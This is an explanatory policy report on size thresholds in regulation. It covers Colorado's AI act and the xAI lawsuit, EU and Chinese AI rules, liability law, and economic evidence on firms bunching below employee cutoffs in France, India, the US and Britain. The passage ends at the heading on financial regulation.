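The xAI lawsuit further delays enforcement. In April, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), issued by the magistrate judge in the case, granted both sides' request for a pause. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order expressly covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file its request by June 11, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such filing by mid-November. This fits the more natural reading of the order, which gives xAI 28 days from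 the adoption of final rules.

Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI files on January 28, and the court rules on April 28. The attorney general could then never act on violations from on or before May 12, 2027. By then the act would have been in force for more than four months, and a deployer that ignored it during that time would face no penalty.

It is unclear how much of xAI's case survives Colorado's 2026 act. The company argued that the 2024 act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the suit, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The department argued that the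 duty to prevent discrimination pushed deployers to adjust their systems by race and sex. The legislature has since repealed that duty, which removes the main target of the equal protection claims. A challenge to the 2026 act would probably have to rest more on compelled speech, since most of the remaining duties require disclosure.

### The European Union's baseline

The AI Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and literacy duty apply regardless of the size of the company or the model. Since February 2025 the Act has banned practices such as social scoring, harmful manipulation, and using software to infer employees' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Even a shop with five staff would break the law if it used a camera to infer its cashiers' moods.

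The maximum fine for a prohibited practice does depend on the company's size. It is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises it is whichever is lower. A small company with €10 million in turnover therefore risks at most €700,000. A large one with €400 million risks up to €35 million, because 7% of its turnover is only €28 million.

The transparency duties, which began to apply in August 2026, depend on what a deployer does with AI. A deployer must tell people when it uses a system to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits, and it must label deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Many deployers do none of these things, so they have nothing to disclose.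 Providers have their own duties, such as ensuring that users are told they are dealing with a chatbot where this is not obvious.

The literacy duty covers far more organisations, since it applies to any company whose staff use AI at work. It required providers and deployers to take measures only to their "best extent", even before the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, softened it. The Act sets no specific fine for breaking the duty and leaves penalties to the member states.

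The Act's heavier duties on deployers come from its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Deployers of these systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Omnibus postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, to August 2028. For most of 2027, a job applicant in Berlin who is rejected with the help of software will have fewer rights under the AI Act than an applicant in Denver will have under Colorado's act. The EU's data protection law already restricts significant decisions made entirely by machine, but many employers keep a person involved, which can take their decisions outside that restriction.

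The Omnibus also extended relief for small firms, such as simplified technical documentation, to "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. This makes providers' duties vary only slightly with company size, because a provider with 700 employees must still meet the same safety requirements for a high-risk system. It changes little for deployers, who do not write that documentation. Colorado's 2024 exemption made duties depend much more sharply on size, since a firm that hired its fiftieth employee would have had to set up a risk programme and begin yearly assessments.

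### China's rules for public services

China applies baseline duties broadly and adds further duties for some providers based on their influence over the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They have no cutoff for compute or company size. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, protect users' personal information, deal with illegal content and handle complaints.

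Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures set no numerical threshold for this tier, so developers cannot calculate whether they fall within it, as they could with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They have to predict whether officials will think their chatbot might sway opinion. The vagueness makes the rule hard to evade but gives officials wide discretion.

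The baseline is narrower than Colorado's in that it excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank that uses a model internally to assess loans therefore has no duties under the measures, but China's personal information law separately requires its automated decisions to be transparent and fair.

### Liability after harm

Ordinary negligence law requires every company to take reasonable care, whether or not an AI statute covers it, but usually penalises a breach only after someone has been hurt. Colorado's legislature removed the duty of reasonable care from its AI act but preserved existing liability law and stated that compliance with the act is no defence.

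When software contributes to unlawful discrimination, the 2026 act also requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each party's part in the violation. A developer is not liable for uses it neither intended nor marketed. If the letting agency's scoring tool illegally disadvantaged disabled applicants, the vendor could be mostly at fault for the design and the agency partly at fault for ignoring complaints. A contract clause that made the agency cover the vendor's share would be void. This protects small deployers, which often have to accept a vendor's standard terms.

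Lawsuits can address only harms that victims can discover and prove. A rejected rental applicant who does not know that software scored the application is unlikely to sue over the score. The notices and explanations that Colorado's act requires may therefore make liability more effective, even though the act gives individuals no new right to sue.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The directive applies to manufacturers of any size and exempts free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside a commercial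 activity. It also covers property damage below €500, which the old directive excluded.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It applies to those who make, substantially modify or supply a product, not to companies that merely use one. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software could sue its manufacturer under the directive, but would need national negligence law to sue the hospital. A job applicant rejected because of biased software could not use the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

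## Why do regulators exempt anyone, and what does a cutoff do to behaviour?

Colorado's 2024 act would have excused many firms with fewer than 50 employees from its costliest duties. Economists call placing lighter duties on smaller firms "tiering". The usual argument for it is that much of the cost of obeying a rule does not depend on a firm's size. A firm that hires five people a year still has to read the rule, work out whether it applies, design a form and train the staff, just as a firm that hires five hundred does.

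### Fixed costs and the case for an exemption

Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* cites a jewellery company with 90 employees, whose vice-president testified that rewriting its application form and job descriptions to comply with disability law had cost $4,000. A company with 9,000 employees might pay about the same to rewrite its form, which would be about a hundredth as much per employee.

The benefits of a rule, by contrast, mostly grow with the amount of activity it covers. A minimum wage does nothing at a firm that employs nobody, and more at a firm with a thousand employees than at one with five. Bradford combines costs and benefits in a simple model. If a rule has a fixed cost *FC*, a further cost of *α* per unit of size and a benefit of *β* per unit of size, regulating a firm costs more than it is worth when

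*FC* + *α* × size > *β* × size, or size < *FC* / (*β* − *α*).

Suppose a safety rule costs each firm €40,000 a year plus €200 per worker, and prevents €1,000 of harm per worker. The rule breaks even at 50 workers (40,000 ÷ 800). At a firm of 20, it would cost €44,000 and prevent €20,000 of harm. At a firm of 200, it would cost €80,000 and prevent €200,000.

Limited enforcement capacity strengthens the argument for exempting small firms. If inspecting a small firm takes nearly as long as inspecting a large one, an agency with few inspectors protects more workers by visiting large firms. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) model administrative costs for both the firm and the agency. They show that when compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiered rules may, under certain conditions, be Pareto-superior to uniform ones (some people gain and nobody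 loses).

Most of the studies that Bradford reviews find that compliance costs small firms more for their size. In one estimate, firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee on complying with federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the figures come from firms, which have a political reason to exaggerate. Existing exemptions distort the comparison in the other direction, because a small firm that follows a weaker rule will report a lower cost.

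### When small firms do more harm

The break-even calculation assumes that workers in small and large firms face the same preventable harm. The law professor Richard Pierce disputes this, arguing that small firms cause a disproportionate share of harm even where they have no exemption. If the rule in the example prevented €2,000 of harm per worker in small firms, the break-even size would fall from 50 workers to about 22.

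Bradford replies that some exemption would still make sense, because a tiny firm does almost no harm but still has to pay the fixed cost. This argument works only if harm grows with the chosen measure of size. Bradford accepts this, and would use hours worked for a minimum wage, money raised for investor protection, and the amount discharged for pollution. A regulator can use a proxy, such as a factory's sales, if it tracks the harm closely. Headcount would be a poor proxy for a laboratory's danger, because a laboratory with only two people can handle a deadly virus.

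Even within workplace safety, "small" can describe a company or a single site. The Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* reports that RAND, a policy institute, found fewer deaths at small single-site businesses than at sites of the same size owned by medium-sized companies. Federal safety regulators put both kinds of site in the same tier.

An exemption can also create harm by moving activity to exempt firms. Compliance raises a regulated firm's costs, so customers may switch to an exempt competitor, or the firm may contract out its most dangerous work to one. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, warns that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt. He adds that a small firm usually has dozens of exemptions, in areas ranging from pollution to employee benefits, so their combined effect may be far larger than the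 effect of any one.

Bradford describes another way an exemption can be wasteful. Suppose that regulating each of five identical small firms costs 100 and brings a benefit of 90. Taken separately, they should all be exempt. But if they merged, regulating the combined firm might cost only 350 and bring a benefit of 450. If the merger cost 50, applying the rule would produce a net gain of 50. An exemption would remove the firms' reason to merge. By the same logic, the fact that a rule would close some small firms does not by itself justify exempting them, since some firms do more harm than their output is worth.

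Exemptions also have running costs. Officials have to draft them and check who qualifies, and firms have to find out whether they do. Bradford concludes that an exemption is worthwhile only if the net loss it prevents exceeds these costs. If a rule is cheap, it may be better to regulate everyone.

### Liability for harm

A legislature can avoid setting a cutoff by letting firms choose their own precautions and making them pay for any harm they cause. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between this kind of liability and rules set in advance. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than the regulator does. Rules work better when firms could not pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. The choice also depends on how much each system costs to run.

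In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell expresses the weakness of liability as a formula. A firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company with €2 million in assets could cause €10 million of harm, and victims would sue half the time. It would take only as much care as if the accident would cost €1 million.

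The regulator in Shavell's model can compel firms to take care but cannot tell which of them are dangerous, so it sets the same standard for every firm. If half the firms could cause €1 million of harm and the other half €9 million, the best uniform standard would be based on the average harm, €5 million. It would be too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

Shavell therefore finds that combining regulation with liability is generally best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose without liability, and the prospect of paying damages leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The combination stops helping when firms have too few assets or are too unlikely to be sued, because then no firm does more than the minimum. A trigger can improve on Shavell's uniform standard to the extent that it identifies which firms are more dangerous.

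As Kaplow notes, small firms often cannot pay large judgments and have less of a reputation to lose, which is a standard reason for regulating in advance. Yet legislatures exempt small firms most often. Inability to pay is also a reason for advance rules on the largest hazards, since even a big company may be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe.

Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because, as Shavell (2012) observes, a court examines a firm's conduct only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. If five firms out of a thousand have an accident, courts examine at most five and can look at each more closely than an inspector could.

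One objection to using both regulation and lawsuits is that courts and regulators make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an activity is valuable enough to society, it may be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits altogether. A firm that has followed the rules would then not have to avoid useful work for fear of a mistaken verdict.

### Why firms stop just below the line

If the safety rule in the earlier example applies only to firms with more than 50 workers, hiring the fifty-first adds about €50,000 a year in compliance costs, on top of that worker's wages. A cutoff that makes the total cost jump like this is called a notch.

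A firm just above the cutoff can comply or shrink. Let *x* be the size it would choose if there were no rule, *T* the cutoff and *F* the compliance cost. Shrinking by one worker costs the firm little, because at its preferred size the last worker brings in only about as much as he or she costs. Each further reduction costs more, since the firm has to give up more valuable work. A simple way to represent this is to make the lost profit ½*k*(*x* − *T*)², where *k* sets how fast the loss grows. The firm stays at the cutoff if

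½*k*(*x* − *T*)² < *F*, or *x* < *T* + √(2*F*/*k*).

With *k* = €1,000 and *F* = €50,000, the square root is 10, so firms that would otherwise have 51 to 60 workers stay at 50. A firm that wants 54 workers gives up €8,000 in profit to avoid a €50,000 cost. One that wants 60 loses €50,000 whether it shrinks or complies. One that wants 61 would lose €60,500 by shrinking, so it complies. The result is bunching, an excess of firms just below the cutoff, with a gap above it.

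If there are 100 firms for every one-worker step in size, the cutoff distorts the size of about 1,000 firms. If we treat size as continuous, these firms lose an average of *F*/3, or about €16,700, a year each and €16.7 million in total. Quadrupling the compliance cost *F* doubles the number of distorted firms and quadruples their average loss, so the total loss rises eightfold.

Legislators can reduce the loss by phasing in the duties. Suppose they divide *F* equally among *n* cutoffs, far enough apart that no firm would shrink past two of them. The range of firms that bunch at each cutoff shrinks to √(2*F*/*nk*), or 1/√*n* of its original width. There are *n* such ranges, so √*n* times as many firms bunch. But each loses 1/*n* as much on average, so the total loss is divided by √*n*. With four cutoffs in the example, 2,000 firms bunch instead of 1,000, but they lose an average of about €4,200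 each, and the total halves to €8.3 million.

Some duties are hard to split this way, because a quarter of an audit may be useless. Every extra cutoff also adds to the running costs that Bradford describes. Splitting duties changes who must comply with what, so a full comparison would have to count the harm that each arrangement prevents.

Bunching is sometimes good for society. A firm at the margin, like the one that wants 60 workers, is equally well off complying or shrinking. Kaplow uses this to show that when such a firm shrinks, the only net change for society is in the harm it causes. Suppose the firm would make 100 units under the rule, each causing €6 of harm, or 50 units as an exempt firm, each causing €10. Shrinking reduces total harm from €600 to €500. If the rule instead cut harm to €2 per unit, shrinking would raise the total from €200 to €500.

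Contrary to the usual case for exemptions, higher compliance costs therefore do not necessarily justify a higher cutoff, because the marginal firm loses as much in profit as it saves on compliance. If exempt production does enough harm, the best exemption can be zero, however expensive compliance is. Kaplow assumes a fixed price, however, so no competitor replaces the output the shrinking firm cuts. If an exempt rival made the missing 50 units in the example, total harm would be €1,000, more than under either version of the rule.

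### Four ways to stay below a cutoff

A firm can get below a cutoff without employing fewer people or producing less. For example, a factory that stores 12 tonnes of a toxic chemical could do this when a safety rule begins at 10 tonnes.

| Response | What the factory does | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Real shrinking | Cuts production and stores 9.9 tonnes | Falls a little, unless an exempt rival takes over the sales |
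| Splitting or restructuring | Transfers half the stock to a sister company next door | None |
| Misreporting | Keeps 12 tonnes and declares 9 | None, but inspectors and firefighters now have the wrong figure |
| Reducing the hazard | Redesigns the process so that it needs only 2 tonnes | Falls sharply |

All four responses count as threshold gaming, since in each the firm acts to stay below the cutoff. But a regulator would want to encourage the redesign and prevent the false declaration. Splitting is harder to judge, because moving half the factory's chemicals to a site 50 kilometres away would reduce the worst possible accident at either site, while only changing the name on one of the tanks would make nothing safer. Legislators can discourage splits that exist only on paper by counting related companies together, as California does with the revenue of AI developers and their affiliates.

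A trigger gives firms a reason to reduce the hazard only if it measures something close to that hazard. If the rule began at 50 employees instead of 10 tonnes, the factory could escape it by replacing workers with machines, without removing any of the chemical. Even a well-chosen trigger rewards only firms that can move from above the threshold to below it. A factory that could cut its stock from 30 tonnes to 15 would still not be exempt, and one that already stores 9 tonnes has no reason under the rule to store less.

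### Measuring bunching

Economists first developed the method for measuring bunching in studies of taxes. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, trace it to Saez's 2010 work on kinks, points where the tax rate on each additional unit of income rises. A kink has a gentler effect than a notch. If firms in the example had to pay €1,000 for each worker above 50, instead of €50,000 for crossing the line, only those that wanted 51 workers or fewer would bunch, though every larger firm would employ one worker fewer than otherwise.

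The economist counts the firms at each size, then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out sizes near the cutoff. The curve estimates how many firms would have been at those sizes without the rule. The excess mass is the number of firms beyond that estimate just below the cutoff, and the missing mass is the shortfall just above it. In the example, the economist expects 100 firms with 50 workers but finds 1,100. The extra 1,000 is ten times the expected number, so the economist can infer that firms up to about ten workers above the cutoff have shrunk.

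In practice, many firms do not respond to a cutoff because they cannot adjust their size or do not notice it. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed a way to account for this using Pakistani tax records. Suppose people pay 5% of their whole income if they earn up to 400,000 rupees, and 10% of it if they earn more. Someone who earns 400,000 keeps 380,000, while someone who earns 420,000 keeps only 378,000. Nobody who noticed the cutoff and could adjust their income would choose to earn 420,000, so researchers can count the people who do to estimate how many cannot or do not respond.

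Kleven and Waseem found that most taxpayers in such ranges did not respond, even though bunching was large. The same correction works for firms. Suppose 1,000 firms want between 51 and 60 workers, but 500 of them are stuck at their existing size. The excess mass is then only 500. But the gap above the cutoff is half full, so an economist can infer that half of the firms could not move, and can therefore double the estimate.

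The method is popular partly because it needs little more than counts. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, lists regulation among the fields that have begun to use it. But counts alone don't show why firms stop at a cutoff. Some might stop at fifty without any rule because it is a round number. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, question how much bunching can reveal about how strongly people respond, unless the economist makes assumptions about what they would otherwise have chosen. Data from before the rule, or from places without it, make those assumptions easier to check. The method can also miss distortions far from the cutoff, such as when a firm with 30 workers abandons a plan to grow to 200.

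Even a perfect estimate of the bunching range does not give the cost of compliance on its own. A range of ten workers implies only that *F* is 50 times *k*. A rule that costs €50,000 produces that range if *k* is €1,000, and a rule that costs €10,000 produces it if *k* is €200. A lower *k* means that firms lose less profit by shrinking, so economists need separate evidence on that loss to work out *F*. If firms do not bunch at all, they may find the rule cheap, expect no inspections, or be unable to change their size.

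Researchers also cannot tell from excess mass whether a firm has dismissed two workers or left them off a form. To tell such responses apart, they have to compare the firm's reported size with something it has less reason to falsify, such as its electricity use, or look up who owns the firms just below the cutoff.

Bunching measures avoidance and, with further assumptions, a rule's cost to firms, but not its benefit. Two rules that each cost firms €50,000 would produce the same bunching even if one saved ten lives a year and the other none. Measuring the benefit requires data on the harm, such as injuries or spills. Comparing firms just below the cutoff with firms just above it can mislead, because firms partly choose which side they are on. If the most dangerous firms would have to spend the most to comply, they will also try hardest to stay below the cutoff, and the rule will look more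 effective than it is.

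## What have employee cutoffs done in workplace regulation?

Many French labour laws apply once a firm reaches 50 employees, one of the most closely studied cutoffs in economics. The number of firms in French tax data drops abruptly at that size.

### France's line at 50 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 covering about 2.2 million French firms a year. At that time, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, an elected body representing staff, and a committee on health, safety and working conditions. It also had to share profits with its workers and file monthly reports on their contracts. Large layoffs became more expensive, and the firm's liability for workplace accidents increased. The basic duty to keep workers safe binds every employer in France, whatever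 its size, so the 50-employee cutoff mainly added procedures and worker representation.

In manufacturing, 416 firms had exactly 49 employees and only 160 had exactly 50. But this pile-up was not the economists' main evidence. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which looks like a straight downward line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A one-off cost of crossing the cutoff would cause only bunching, and the old line would resume further up. An extra cost for every worker would push the line down for all larger firms. In the economists' model, the number of large firms falls to a fraction *T* of what the old line predicts:

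*T* = 1/(1 + *t*)ᵐ, where *m* = (*β* − 1)/(1 − *θ*).

Here *t* is the extra cost as a share of each worker's pay, *β* is the steepness of the line, and *θ* is the percentage by which output grows when the workforce grows by 1%. With *β* at about 1.8 and *θ* at 0.8, *m* is 4. The main estimate of *t* was 2.3%, which means about 9% fewer firms at each size well above the cutoff. The estimated cost depends heavily on *θ*. It falls to 0.7% if *θ* is 0.9 and rises to 5.9% if *θ* is 0.5.

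The cost of reaching 50 workers was small. A charge of 2.3% for each of fifty workers would total 115% of one worker's pay, but the data implied an offsetting saving of 94%. The fiftieth worker therefore adds compliance costs of about a fifth of one worker's pay, and each further worker adds 2.3%. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the saving arises because firms can use the information they must collect for the government to run their business better. In the terms of the bunching method, the cost is a small notch followed by a steady charge. In the model, it is still enough to deter all firms from having between 50 and 58 workers.

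If wages can fall freely, the estimated loss to society is 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of this is the compliance cost, and the output lost because firms are the wrong size is only 0.02% of GDP. If wages adjust by only 70%, unemployment rises and the loss reaches 3.4%. The economists chose 70% so that the model would reproduce the gap in structural unemployment between France and the United States, so they in effect attribute the whole gap to these rules. Two other methods gave similar values, 67% and 62%. Even so, the 3.4% figure depends at least as much on how French wages adjust as on what firms do near the cutoff.

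Garicano and colleagues treated the compliance cost as waste because pay did not fall above the cutoff, as it might have if workers valued councils and committees enough to accept less money. They acknowledged that safety committees might prevent accidents and save on public health care, but they did not measure accidents, so the 3.4% figure excludes any safety benefit.

### Were the firms at 49 really that small?

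Employers report the headcounts in the tax data. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated the headcounts from social security records for 2002 to 2015, which list each job with its dates and hours, and found that the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

Far from the 50-employee cutoff, about half of firms declared fewer employees than social security records showed, possibly because they counted carelessly. Near the cutoff, the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 exactly two, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49. Traces of this pattern remained among firms more than 20 employees over the cutoff. Errors in the social security records would also have made firms with 48 employees unusually likely to declare one too many,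 but they were not.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much. France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees, and employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison. Firms also seemed to change their real behaviour, since investment per worker and working hours both rose just below the cutoff. The economists could not attribute the drop to firms splitting themselves up either, because it also appeared among independent firms.

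Askenazy and colleagues argue that tax officials had little reason to check a firm's headcount, because its tax bill generally did not depend on it. Labour inspectors looked for undeclared workers, but a firm could declare every worker properly to social security and still give the wrong total on its tax return.

The wrong total was useful because employees and unions relied on it. The legal duty to have a works council depended on the number of full-time-equivalent staff over many months. Only labour inspectors and an auditor appointed by the works council had a right to all the data needed to calculate that number, so staff without a council could not prove that they were entitled to one. They and their unions could look up only the size the employer had declared. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but not at a recalculated size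 of 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no record of a council election.

Even with the data, a dispute over headcount could take years. In 2009, workers at one firm sued for profit-sharing they said it owed them for 2005. The two sides' auditors disagreed by less than one employee in each of the three months that decided the case. For January 2005, one counted 50.00 workers and the other 49.67. France's highest civil court settled the case in the workers' favour in 2017.

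If firms only pretended to stay small, the cutoff slowed growth less than the tax data suggest. Firms that declared 49 employees added as many workers the next year, by the recalculated count, as firms that declared 50 or more. Value added per worker was also similar above and below the cutoff. But profits were about €6,400 per employee at firms declaring 40 to 49 workers and €5,300 at firms above the cutoff, a difference of about €55,000 a year for a firm of 50.

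Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this difference to works councils and profit-sharing. They seem to have miscalculated a council's budget, which is 0.2% of payroll. They put it at €29,000, but 50 workers at about €29,000 each make a payroll of €1.45 million, and 0.2% of that is €2,900. Correcting this lowers the explained part to about €30,000. Much of that money goes to workers, so it is not necessarily a loss to society, but it is a cost to owners and gives them a reason to stay below the cutoff.

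Garicano and colleagues can still defend part of their result. They had already obtained similar estimates from social security data, and they attributed this to the lower number of large firms rather than the peak at 49. Their series, however, left out almost a quarter of jobs, mostly short or poorly paid ones. When Askenazy and colleagues put such jobs back, they saw neither a peak nor a lasting drop. But a 9% drop is much harder to see on a graph than a peak, and they did not re-estimate the model with their data. They also do not argue that the rules cost firms nothing, since firms would then have little reason to misreport.

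The evidence therefore supports a real cost to owners but gives little reason to trust the 3.4% figure, which assumes that firms above the cutoff obey rules that many of them ignored. An earlier study for France's statistics office also found only slight threshold effects in 2006 data, according to Fondation iFRAP, a French think tank. Still, the larger estimates influenced policy. Supporters of a 2019 law that softened the cutoffs cited the work of Garicano and colleagues. Several duties now apply only after a firm has stayed above the cutoff for five years in a row.

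### Innovation just below the line

A firm that wants to stay below 50 employees has less reason to invent products that would make it grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched patents to the tax records of about 182,000 French firms. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size, dipped just below 50 employees, and then rose more slowly.

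Firms near the cutoff might differ from others in many ways, so the economists also looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products grew. A French firm that already sold cars to China, for example, would have benefited from China's car boom whatever its own plans. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less.

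The reluctance affected minor inventions, while patents in the top 10% by later citations showed almost no dip below the cutoff. A firm that must pay the costs of crossing the cutoff anyway has a reason to pursue an invention that takes it well past that point, rather than one that takes it from 49 workers to 52.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, lowering yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The 5.7% estimate is much less certain than the dip. It depends on how much more slowly patenting rises with firm size above the cutoff than below it. The estimated slopes are 1.71 above and 1.80 below, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. In their simulations, the middle half of the estimates runs from about 1% to 10%.

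The study also relies on self-declared headcounts. Misreporting should hide the dip, because it moves larger firms, which patent more, into the group reporting 49 employees. But it could create a dip if most of the firms that misreport never patent. Matching the patents to social security records would help settle this.

### India's line at ten workers

*Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (Amirapu and Gechter, 2020) studies India, where establishments with ten or more workers must register with the government, pay social security contributions and meet various workplace safety requirements. It uses the 2005 Economic Census, which covers almost 42 million establishments outside farming. The analysis allowed for misreporting from the start, because the census figures come from owners, who may fear that inspectors will see their answers.

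Small business owners described ushering employees out of the back door when an inspector arrived, which works for a few employees but not for fifty. Amirapu and Gechter therefore assumed that hiding each additional worker is harder than hiding the last, so large firms report their size almost accurately. They could then set aside the sizes just above the cutoff and compare the number of small firms with the number of much larger ones. They estimate that the rules raise the cost of labour by 35% per worker. If they had not allowed for misreporting, the estimate would have been 101%.

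This approach could also help with the French dispute, because it would test only whether there are too few large firms, not whether there is a peak at 49 employees. Garicano and colleagues say the shortage of large firms drives their estimate.

The Indian figure is about fifteen times the French one, and the content of the rules may not be the main reason. Amirapu and Gechter found higher costs in states with more corruption and lower costs in states that had limited inspectors' powers. Government-owned establishments showed no significant increase, while businesses run by women or members of disadvantaged castes and tribes faced higher costs than others.

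These patterns are consistent with owners facing demands for bribes once they reach ten workers. Rules from 1948 required whitewashed walls, earthen pots of drinking water and red buckets of sand, and did not accept water coolers or fire extinguishers as substitutes. An inspector could find a violation in almost any factory, even a safe one, and ask for money to overlook it. However, the link with corruption is a correlation, and the method cannot show which rules cost the most. It also cannot detect one-off costs, because they affect reported sizes in the same way as misreporting.

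India's most disputed labour law requires most establishments with more than 100 workers to get permission before laying anyone off. Amirapu and Gechter found only a small and statistically insignificant effect at that cutoff. A well-known rule can therefore matter less to firms than a set of minor rules that subjects them to inspections.

### Safety duties that bind every employer

Some of India's safety rules do not apply to workplaces with fewer than ten workers. The United States and Britain impose a general safety duty on employers of every size, and use cutoffs mainly to exempt small employers from paperwork and routine inspections.

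In the United States, the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires each employer to provide a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause covers dangers for which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard. To prove a violation, the agency must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that it could feasibly be reduced. A roofing company with three workers has the same duty as a car manufacturer, though its fine may be lower because the Act requires the agency to consider the size of the business.

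Employers that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous year do not have to keep routine injury records. The count covers the whole company, so a chain of small shops does not qualify if it has more than ten employees in total. Exempt employers must still report deaths within eight hours, and amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions within 24 hours. They must also keep full records if the Bureau of Labor Statistics selects them for its yearly injury survey.

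Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts read this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which has no such margin in favour of safety. The employer also has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Employers with fewer than five employees need not write down their safety policy or the findings of their risk assessments, but they still have to assess the risks.

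Britain also has no headcount cutoff for safety committees, which France required at 50 employees. A British employer must set one up when at least two union-appointed safety representatives ask, so an employer could not avoid the duty by declaring 49 employees. In 2015 Britain narrowed its general duty based on hazard, exempting self-employed people whose work poses no risk to others unless they work in listed activities such as construction and farming.

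### Injuries and deaths at small workplaces

Whether small workplaces are more dangerous depends on whether one counts injuries or deaths. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, American workplaces with ten or fewer employees report some of the lowest injury rates. But researchers at RAND, led by John Mendeloff, found in 2006 that death rates generally fell as workplaces got larger.

One explanation is that small workplaces do different work, which causes fewer strained backs and more falls from roofs. Another is that they record fewer of their injuries. An employer can leave a sprained wrist out of a survey much more easily than it can hide a death. Similarly, French employers could understate their headcount where nobody checked it, but not in their social security records. If under-recording is the reason, a regulator that judged small firms by their reported injuries would exempt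 them based on bad data.

Company headcount is also an unreliable guide to how dangerous a workplace is. RAND found more deaths at small sites when a medium-sized company owned them.

Inspections prevent injuries. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales. Because the state chose the workplaces at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of firms on either side of a cutoff.

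An inspection that cuts injuries by the same percentage prevents far fewer at a small site. If three in every hundred workers are injured each year and an inspection reduces this by 9.4%, it would prevent about one injury a year at a site with 400 workers, and one about every 44 years at a site with eight. Unless small sites are much more dangerous, this is a good reason to exempt small employers from routine inspections, but not from the safety duty, which costs the agency nothing until someone complains or gets hurt.

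American policy roughly follows this logic. In its yearly spending laws, Congress has barred OSHA from routinely inspecting employers with ten or fewer employees in industries with below-average injury rates, though OSHA can still respond to complaints and deaths. Congress has also barred OSHA from spending any money on enforcement at farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp, even after a worker has died. The general duty still applies to those farms.

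## What have size cutoffs done in financial regulation?

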